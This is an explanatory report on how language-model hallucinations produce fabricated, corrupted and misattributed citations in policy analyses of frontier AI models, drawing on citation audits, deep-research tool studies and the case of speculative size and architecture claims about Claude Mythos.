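# How AI-generated technical analyses distort policy understanding of frontier AI models

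## Analyses of frontier AI models and how their sources can fail

Officials, legislators and defence staff rely on written analyses to understand what the most capable AI models are and what they can do. Language models now write part or all of many such texts, and they can cite sources that do not exist or credit real sources with something they do not contain. In April 2026 the South African government withdrew its draft national AI policy because of false references, sixteen days after publishing it for comment. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained "various fictitious sources", according to the government news agency SAnews (*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). One of them, according to Daily Maverick (2026), was a nonexistent 2024 paper attributed to a real law journal, which the drafters had cited to justify their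 category of high-risk AI.

The South African draft dealt with AI governance in general, not the design of any particular model. Most documented cases in government are similar, in that they concern health, cyber threats or AI policy at large. They are still relevant to frontier models because the people who write and read briefs on those models use the same tools. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the advisory firm Penta Group. Asked where they were most likely to use AI, 42% named background research on policies and issues, and 40% named writing and editing statements, memos and reports. The figures are self-reported and don't show how many of those memos were about AI models.

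### Models and the documents about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. A model's architecture is its internal design, which covers its size, the kinds of layers it has, and how they connect. A layer is one stage of calculation that takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, which the developer sets by training. For example, a simple layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has one parameter, called a weight, for every pair of input and output, plus a constant for each output, which makes 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,001,000 parameters. Large models stack many layers, most of them far bigger than this one. People often use the parameter count as a rough measure of a model's size, but it is a poor guide to ability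 because models with the same count can differ greatly in how they were trained.

The closest source for most facts about a model's abilities is its system card, in which the developer reports the model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. An independent evaluation is a test by a body other than the developer. Both are primary sources, meaning documents or measurements in which a fact first appears. Think-tank papers, consultancy reports and news articles mostly repeat such facts second-hand, as do many expert reports for governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for instance, is meant as an evidence base for policy decisions, but it found the existing evidence limited enough that it recommended policies for generating more. A source chain is the series of documents through which a claim passes, which may run from a system card to a newspaper, then to a think-tank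 paper, and finally to a committee brief.

Much of the evidence that regulators receive comes from informal sources. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the evidence from 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI (each a proposed rule or a request for information). Websites were the largest category. In comments from businesses, the expected number of research articles was 83% lower than the expected number of websites. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Tran and colleagues do not treat peer review as a measure of quality, and in a field this fast a preprint may be the only account available. Still, a regulator who opens a website or a preprint cannot assume that anyone has checked its references.

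An AI-generated analysis is a report, brief or article whose text or references came mostly or entirely from a language model, whether or not its publisher discloses this. Some come from deep-research tools, which are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. The citations make these reports look as if someone has already checked them.

### Fabricated, corrupted and misattributed

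Suppose a developer releases a model called Quillon-3. In the system card, the developer reports that the model passed two of nine hacking tests, and gives no parameter count. An outside laboratory then publishes its own evaluation. A few weeks later, a legislative aide receives an AI-generated brief on Quillon-3.

The brief gives the model's size as 900 billion parameters and cites an article, "Scaling Behaviour in Quillon-3", in a well-known computing journal. The citation is fabricated, as no such article exists in that journal or anywhere else.

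Later, the brief cites the outside laboratory's evaluation. The title is right, but the year is wrong, one of the four listed authors did not work on the project, and the link opens a paper about image compression. This is a corrupted citation, which refers to a real work but gives a wrong title, author, date, link or identifier.

On its last page, the brief cites the system card for the claim that Quillon-3 failed all of its hacking tests. The citation details are all correct, but the developer had reported two passes. This is a misattributed claim, a statement credited to a real source or person that did not make it.

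Each failure requires a different check. Searching for the title will usually expose the fabricated article but not the corrupted citation, because the laboratory's evaluation is real and will appear in the results. Finding the corrupted citation requires comparing every field with the publisher's record. Clicking the link is less reliable. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found some with a valid identifier that led to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who clicks and sees a genuine paper may stop checking. If the link is dead, the page may still have existed once. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate links that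 once worked from links that never existed. The misattributed claim can be found only by reading the system card, because the footnote itself is correct.

The remedies also differ. If a citation is corrupted, an editor can correct the footnote, and the sentence may be able to stay. If the citation is fabricated, the sentence has no support. A misattributed claim has to be removed even though its footnote is accurate. According to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), several commercial citation checkers return only "real" or "fake" without identifying the wrong field, so users cannot tell whether to correct the footnote or delete the sentence.

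Researchers draw the line between fabricated and corrupted citations in different places, which changes their totals. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, audited papers on computing education and confirmed 30 "hallucinated" references. Thirteen appeared to be entirely invented. The other 17 paired a real title with false authors, and sometimes a false venue or year, which makes them corrupted citations under the definitions above. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, counted only references whose titles do not exist, so their method would have excluded all 17. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts any citation with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. Comparing rates from these studies therefore requires checking what each team counted.

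Corrupted references are also common, at least when a model writes them unaided. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. The test covered academic papers, not system cards, but the lower accuracy on recent papers is relevant to analyses of current frontier models because nearly everything worth citing about them is recent.

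### How anyone knows that AI was involved

In AI research, a hallucination is an output that looks plausible but contains false or invented information. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes it from human misinformation by its origin, because a person may be biased, mistaken or lying, while a model has no beliefs and no intent to deceive. A careless researcher, a fraudster and a chatbot can all produce the same bad footnote, so the footnote alone does not show that AI wrote the text.

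In April 2026 Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" for the false references, but this was only an inference. The best evidence came a month later, when the head of the department told Parliament that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the draft, as Moonstone reported in *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Their admission establishes that ChatGPT had a part in the draft, but not that it invented each false reference, because the department was still investigating whether the references had come from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish.

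When people paste text from a chatbot, fragments of its internal formatting sometimes come along. George (2026) recounts in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* that The Washington Post found one such marker, "oaicite", on dozens of footnotes in a US government report on children's health. The marker is strong evidence tying a particular footnote to OpenAI's software, but it does not show whether the cited work is real or who wrote the paragraph above the footnote. Because anyone can delete the marker, its absence does not show that a document was written without a chatbot.

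Often the only evidence that AI was used in a report is its pattern of errors. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined a 2025 report on AI agents by the consultancy KPMG and found that only five of its 45 citations accurately matched their sources. Forty faulty citations are hard to explain by ordinary carelessness, so it is reasonable to infer that AI was involved. But GPTZero has a commercial interest in that inference, and the AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1563* (2026), rightly records the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

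The case is much weaker with a single footnote. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author lists did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the publisher's data was wrong and the printed reference was correct. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee or working-group reports, which people cite in many different ways. The team checked the 225 most suspicious of these by hand, along with 239 references whose titles a search had failed to find. Of those 464 references, 30 contained fabricated information.

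Zhao and colleagues traced 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and found that some share had always failed to match any known work, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. They attribute only the later excess over that baseline to language models. They estimate the excess at 146,932 references for 2025, but their method cannot identify which ones. A false reference can also be copied from an earlier paper. Ansari traced one from the NeurIPS set to an early version of another paper and suggests that a model had learned it from there, but a person copying from that paper's bibliography would have produced the same reference. Software that estimates whether AI wrote a passage cannot reliably settle the question. George notes that these detectors are imperfect and that a false positive can unfairly damage a reputation.

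A wrong footnote alone does not prove AI use, so each case in later sections carries one of three labels for AI involvement: admission, marker or inference.

### Real, relevant and influential

After a journalist finds an invented reference in a policy paper, people can be describing the policy as "based on" AI fabrications within a day. That phrase conflates three questions: whether the reference is real, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim affected a decision. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The brief's citation for Quillon-3's 900 billion parameters is fabricated, but the figure might be correct, and the aide might skip that page. Meanwhile, a committee member might quote the misattributed sentence about hacking tests, whose footnote looks flawless.

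Even careful people working without AI can misjudge whether a source supports a claim. Tran and colleagues compare their own preprint figure with an earlier finding that citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. That finding comes from *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), whose US figures are for academic publications in the Web of Science index that contain the words "AI" and "policy". Of these, 3 of 108 cited a preprint in 2015, and 580 of 1,535 did in 2024. The reference and the growth are real, but many readers will take "policy documents" to mean papers that governments issue, and nothing in the footnote would correct them.

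Influence on a decision is the hardest of the three to establish, and even a government citation does not establish it. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will hold up in court. Surveys provide little better evidence. In the Penta Group survey, 27% of policymakers said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, but this does not show that AI changed a vote or a rule. Better evidence would be drafts of a rule from before and after the analysis arrived, or an official's own account of changing position because of it. South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft AI policy for public comment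 with the false references already in it, but it is unknown whether they played any part in that approval. The policy was withdrawn because journalists had exposed the references.

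## How language models produce false citations

### Writing a reference from memory

The Quillon-3 brief cites a fabricated article, "Scaling Behaviour in Quillon-3". This explanation assumes that the model had no web access when it wrote the brief. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

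After the model writes the brief's sentence about 900 billion parameters, it is likely to add a footnote, because similar sentences in its training text usually have one. The footnote's surname is likely to be one that often appears on papers about scaling, so the supposed author may well be a real researcher. The likely co-authors are people who have published with that researcher. The model builds the title from words common in titles on the subject, plus the name Quillon-3 from the footnoted sentence. It chooses a computing journal to fit the title and a recent year to fit the release date. Each choice is plausible given the earlier ones, but the model never looks up the article.

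The model writes real references in the same way as false ones. A real reference comes out right when it appeared in the training text often enough to make the correct token far likelier than the others at every step. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). All three titles were plausible for a machine-learning researcher, but none was correct. The years were also wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001.

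Invented references tend to vary from one attempt to the next, while real ones recur. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models. Titles that only one model produced matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced. When Naser asked the models questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. False citations appear when someone asks for sources, as an aide who wants a credible brief usually will.

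Cleaner training text would not entirely solve the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on a model's errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Suppose someone uses the model to sort an even mix of valid and false statements, accepting those the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. The model's own rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, minus two correction terms that are usually small. The sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but hard for birthdays, which follow none and have 364 wrong dates for each right one. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once,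 the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date it learned from was correct.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that rarity in the training text doesn't neatly explain false references. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so relatively few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store bibliographic records, compared with a database of titles. For a system card published last month, though, rarity probably is the explanation, since the training text may mention it once or not at all.

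### Why guessing pays

A model can learn to answer "I don't know", and developers train models after pretraining partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability *p* of being correct scores *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank, even when *p* is 1%.

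Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle one as 2; the 2026 paper has it right.) Say a model has an 80% chance of being right about the year of a paper. Answering earns 0.8 points on average with no penalty, 0.6 with a penalty of 1, and 0.2 with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 9 it loses a full point, and the model does better to leave the year out.

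Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most. Their 2026 experiment shows that this kind of grading can make a method that reduces errors look worse. Four models, each from a different leading developer, attempted 4,326 short factual questions twice and gave no answer if their two attempts disagreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors this way, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. With a penalty of one point per error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also lost accuracy but scored higher when errors were penalized.

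So a developer who wants to rank first for accuracy has a reason not to use the method. The experiment did not test whether developers have rejected such methods for that reason. The argument also explains fabricated references better than misattributed claims, because a model that misreports a result from a system card in its input is not guessing at missing information.

### How often the references are false

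*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked all 636 references in 84 short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. Naser reports that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. People still quote these figures, but both models are long obsolete.

By 2025, researchers had turned to what makes the fabrication rate rise or fall. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on better-known and lesser-known mental health topics. According to Naser, 6% of the references on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28% to 29% for lesser-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

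Naser's own audit covered four academic fields and ten models from six developers. The share of false references ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures depend heavily on the cutoff Naser chose. Software compared each reference with three scholarly databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted any reference scoring under 80 as false. But when Naser had another AI model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, that model judged 71 to be real papers. With a cutoff of 65, the range drops to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

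Most of the difference therefore consists of corrupted citations, as defined here, so the lower range better indicates how often a model cites something that doesn't exist. But the scores can't cleanly separate corrupted citations from invented ones. An invented title that shares half its words with a real one and happens to have the right year would score 50, which Naser classes as a distorted version of the real paper.

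Two of Naser's results have opposite implications for citations about frontier models. References on AI and language processing were false less often (26.6%) than those in any other field, while those on structural engineering were false most often (50.1%). But all ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, by 19.1 percentage points overall. Rao and Callison-Burch also found lower accuracy on recent papers.

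Newer models did not always do better. The rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. These are all small, cheap models, and the developers' largest models may behave differently.

The July 2026 physics test is closer to how people now work, because its tools could search the web. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, gave three mid-2025 tools the background and goal of eight research projects and asked for relevant papers. They checked the 641 references that the human experts had not found. Of these, 22 (3%) were fabricated, while 408 (64%) cited real papers but got at least one detail wrong, most often the first author. ChatGPT Deep Research fabricated none of its 139 references and got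 108 completely right. A small, fast version of Gemini produced 21 of the 22 fabrications.

When Hell and colleagues repeated one of the eight projects with a 2026 model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5, all 40 references they checked were correct in every field. That is a large improvement, but the sample is small. A tool that got 7% of its references wrong would still produce 40 correct ones in a row about one time in eighteen. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, found a similar but less complete improvement. They tried to make ChatGPT 5 fabricate a whole citation and could not, but its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors or invalid identifiers. They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve.

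Even a low error rate can make a false reference likely in a long bibliography. If each reference has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 67 references has about a 74% chance of containing at least one false reference (1 − 0.98^67). At 0.5% per reference, the chance is still about 29%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because some writers paste in whole lists from a chatbot while others check every item. At the same average rate, fewer reports would then contain a false reference, but some would contain many.

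### What the false references look like

Ansari classified the 100 false citations that expert reviewers missed at NeurIPS 2025 according to their main fault. Sixty-six were wholly invented, and 27 mixed real details with false ones. Four had a working identifier that belonged to a different paper. Two contained placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname" in place of the author's name. The remaining one had a plausible title in the right field but matched no actual work.

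Ansari also assigned each citation a secondary fault, which in 29 cases was an identifier leading to an unrelated paper. Many of these citations are among the 66 wholly invented ones, so adding the two percentages would count many citations twice. A model can easily give a nonexistent paper a working identifier. The preprint server arXiv, for instance, numbers its papers consecutively within each month, so almost any number of the right form and size will open a real paper.

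Citations that mix real and false details can be harder to spot. One lists nine power-systems engineers who did publish together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and page numbers. A reviewer who recognised the names would have had little reason to check the other details.

The 66% share of complete fabrications in the NeurIPS set is much higher than the share in the physics test, where corrupted references outnumbered fabricated ones by more than eighteen to one. The main reason is probably that GPTZero assembled the NeurIPS set by looking for citations it could not verify, which favours complete fabrications over real papers with a wrong author. AI involvement is also inferred, and Ansari classified all the citations alone. The set is good evidence of the forms false citations take, but it can't show how often a model fabricates one.

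### When the tool searches the web

A deep-research tool looks things up, which removes the main cause of fabricated references, but it also adds steps that can introduce errors into true statements. Suppose such a tool had written the Quillon-3 brief.

The tool first turns the request into search queries. A query about the model's size may return rumours and fan pages, because the developer never published a parameter count. The tool then selects a few results to open, and can easily pick a news article over the system card that the article describes. When it tries to read a result, a paywall may block the page, or the tool may extract a passage but omit the sentence that qualifies it.

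The tool then summarizes the text, often in several rounds. "Passed two of nine hacking tests" becomes "failed most of its hacking tests" in the notes, and "failed its hacking tests" in the draft. Finally, the tool cites the system card, which was the source, so the brief attributes to the card a claim that the card doesn't make. The tool can also put a citation on the wrong sentence, or drop one of two that a sentence needs.

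A language model still writes the summary and the final text by predicting tokens, so it can mix material from its training with what it has just read. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests deep-research tools on academic surveys, gives an example. OpenAI's Deep Research accurately described a real paper on database queries but credited it to Kulkarni, who was not among its authors. Kulkarni had published on the same subject, in a paper that Deep Research did not cite. The model had probably learned to associate Kulkarni with the subject in training.

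Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors to the step that introduced them. They ran three open-source tools (AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions and kept the intermediate text. An AI judge then compared samples of each step's output with the material the step had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if that material did not support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

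| Share of sampled output with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final assembly of the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which summarise each page separately, were more reliable than AI-Q, which merges all the pages that a query returns. The tools also run on different models, so the merging may not explain the whole difference.

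Cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The low scores had different causes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the tool's own internal notes instead of a web page, so those claims can't be checked, though they aren't necessarily false. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model throughout, and 95% of the errors in its reports were statements that the material didn't support. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. The judge's labels are approximate, matching those of human annotators for 76% of a 50-sentence sample.

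### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

Estimates of how accurately commercial tools cite sources vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and deep-research tools, found accuracy between 40% and 80%. It also found that 97.5% of statements from Perplexity's deep-research mode had no support in any of the tool's own sources. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark built from 100 tasks set by Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

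In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links. For each citation, they separately checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, all but one of 2,159 link checks succeeded and 93.7% of pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of citations supported the facts. An official who checked such a report by clicking a few links could therefore see working, relevant pages and miss the unsupported claims.

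The support figures are probably somewhat too low, because the AI judge failed any citation it was uncertain about. A link at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even those it wasn't meant to support. Some of the questions came from DeepResearch Bench, where the published scores were far higher, so the choice of models and scoring rules evidently matters a great deal. The gap is not evidence that tools got worse between 2025 and 2026.

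Onweller and colleagues found that models' citations supported their claims less often when the models could search more. As the limit on tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the rate of support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. A long list of sources is therefore a poor reason to trust a report. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

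Small changes to a tool can help a little. Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to AI-Q's instructions, telling the model that assembles the report not to use information without a citation. Over 50 questions, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving that model the original extracts instead of the research notes had almost the same effect, raising the share to 69.7%.

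## Why claims about frontier models are hard to get right

An AI tool that searches carefully and cites accurately can still describe a frontier model incorrectly, because the relevant facts may not be public. Most leading developers don't disclose the size or design of their models. The newest models are also released after the training data of older ones ends, so an older model may have no information about them. Summaries of test results tend to leave out the test conditions, and people often write up guesses in the same style as measurements. Coverage of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, contained errors of all four kinds.

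### What developers do not publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models, from the training data to the effects after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were least open about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once a model is in use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

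The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that 2025 was the first year with revised indicators, and the index also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Among companies scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The totals cover far more than size and architecture, so they can't show how many companies disclose a parameter count.

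Anthropic has published little about how Mythos is built. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first version, the section on training and characteristics describes the sources of the training data, the company's web crawler and the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. The section gives no parameter count and doesn't describe the model's layers. The table of contents covers more than 240 pages of tests and appendices but has no entry for either subject. In June 2026 Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about that release, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

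Any figure or design attributed to Mythos is therefore an outsider's estimate at best. Such estimates can be useful if they come with a method, but most of those that circulated did not.

### Ten trillion parameters

Anthropic's description of the model's size comes from a leaked draft. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, published by Fortune on 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had left a draft blog post and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described a new tier of model as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", which had been Anthropic's largest. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a new model. Nolan's report contains no parameter count.

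Within three days, a parameter count was circulating as part of the leak. Smith's *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model* listed 10 trillion parameters among the leaked details. The article's "AI-Generated" label counts as an admission of AI use, and its only source is a YouTube video. Most of the other pages on Mythos discussed here have no comparable evidence of who or what wrote them, so they are examples of errors, not evidence of AI use.

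PixelMind AI's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* also gives a figure of about 10 trillion parameters and cites Fortune as its source. Nolan's report in Fortune has no such figure, so the claim looks misattributed. A third article, *Claude Mythos 5*, correctly explains that the figure comes from speculation in secondary coverage and that Anthropic has not confirmed it. But its subtitle is "When 10 Trillion Parameters Reach Main Street", and a later heading tells small businesses that they don't need a "10T-parameter model", so a reader who skims the headings will see the figure without the caveat.

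AlgeriaTech built the most on the figure. It adds that only 800 billion to 1.2 trillion of the parameters are active for any one token, an estimate it credits to unnamed "independent researchers". It also states that Anthropic dedicated clusters of the network to cybersecurity, academic research and complex software engineering. Those fields closely match the leaked draft, where Anthropic wrote that the model scored much higher than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Someone seems to have turned a list of test subjects into a list of the model's parts. AlgeriaTech then uses this design to estimate running costs and predict what competitors will build. The article lists well-regarded sources at the end, including Fortune, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model, but it doesn't link the parameter count to any of them.

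The name "Mythos 5" can also mislead. Nolan reported that the leaked draft used the name Claude Mythos, with no number. Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview, but people spreading the rumour had called it Mythos 5 from the start. In June Anthropic gave that name to its successor, so a search for the size of Mythos 5 can now return March rumours about the earlier model.

Better-sourced estimates have problems too. *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*, an August 2026 Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, relays industry estimates from the Financial Times of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. But Anthropic describes these as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If so, at least one estimate is wrong, unless the companies and the estimators are counting different things.

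The true figure could still be near 10 trillion. According to the same story, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ByteDance is training a model with as many as 10 trillion. But the people who repeated the 10 trillion figure in spring gave no basis for it. An official recording the model's size should write "undisclosed" and say who made any estimate they include.

### The looped transformer

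The claim about the model's architecture has a better technical basis, so it is easier to mistake for a finding. Blockchain News traces it to posts on X from 12 April 2026 that linked Mythos to a ByteDance paper on "looped" language models.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In an ordinary transformer, the text passes once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, has a few ordinary layers at the start and end, and a block in the middle that runs many times with the same parameters, taking its own output as its next input. If the block has four layers and runs 16 times, it does 64 layers' worth of calculation but stores only four layers' worth of parameters. The model can also, in principle, run more loops on harder problems.

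Each loop updates a list of numbers, *h*, which represents the text at that point:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*·*h*ₜ + *B*·*e* + Transformer(*h*ₜ, *e*)

Here *e* is the original input after the first layers have processed it. Adding it again on every loop stops the calculation from drifting away from the question. The learned settings *A* and *B* control how much of the previous state and how much of the input are carried forward. If *A* enlarges the state by 5% on every loop, ten loops enlarge it by 63%, and training can fail. A 2026 method called Parcae prevents this by forcing *A* to shrink the state on every loop. Its developers report that a looped model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion.

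This is real research, but none of it shows what Anthropic built. In April, the developer Kye Gomez combined it into OpenMythos, a working program that anyone can download. The project's description opens with a disclaimer that it is a "theoretical reconstruction based solely on publicly available research and speculation" and has no connection to Anthropic. It introduces the looped design as something Mythos "is suspected" to have.

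Further down, Gomez hedges less. After explaining how loops help a model combine facts in new ways, Gomez adds, "This is why Mythos feels qualitatively different from other models on novel questions". Gomez also writes that Mythos "almost certainly" uses some mechanism for deciding when to stop looping. Gomez then presents good reasoning and inconsistent factual recall as an observable trait of Mythos, and offers the looped design as the explanation. Gomez gives no test results for this observation, and at the time only Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the model.

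The reference list does not fill the gap. It lists seven posts on X, followed by research on looped models and related techniques. The links to two of the posts, which are credited to different people, contain the same post number. Post numbers on X are unique, so at least one link is wrong.

Other writers described the project in very different terms:

| Source | Description of OpenMythos |
|---|---|
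| Çelebi (2026), in *OpenMythos project attempts to reconstruct Claude Mythos design* | A theoretical design, neither leaked nor reverse-engineered |
| Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) | A "code-level reconstruction" that offers a "falsifiable hypothesis" |
| Gr4Ig (2026), in *Reasoning Depth, Not Model Scale* | "Informed speculation, not a leak", but later "reverse-engineering" |
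| PaperAgent, in *OpenMythos* | A reimplementation of Mythos by a developer who "reverse-engineered it" |

Reverse engineering means working out a design by examining the finished product, but Gomez had no access to it and worked from papers and posts about other systems. Tech Newsday's description is more accurate, but "falsifiable" is too strong. Running the code can show whether the loops are stable and whether extra loops change the output, but the results would be the same whatever design Anthropic had used. Only someone with inside knowledge of Mythos could tell whether the code matches its design.

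A caveat can have little effect even when it is stated clearly. Gr4Ig, a firm writing for businesses, acknowledges at the start of its briefing that Anthropic has not published the architecture. It then advises companies to prepare their infrastructure for looped models and says that the number of loops "is now a cost dimension". A manager who skips to the recommendations would be budgeting for a design that nobody has confirmed.

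The looped design also fits poorly with the 10-trillion figure, because the main attraction of looping is that it needs fewer parameters. Gomez suggests that Mythos could have "hundreds of billions" in total, and the largest version of OpenMythos has one trillion. A brief that describes Mythos as a looped model with 10 trillion parameters would be combining two separate guesses that differ about its size by a factor of ten or more.

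### When the writer's knowledge is out of date

A model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. Unless it searches the web or the user gives it newer text, it has no information about models released after that, so it may describe a real model as a rumour.

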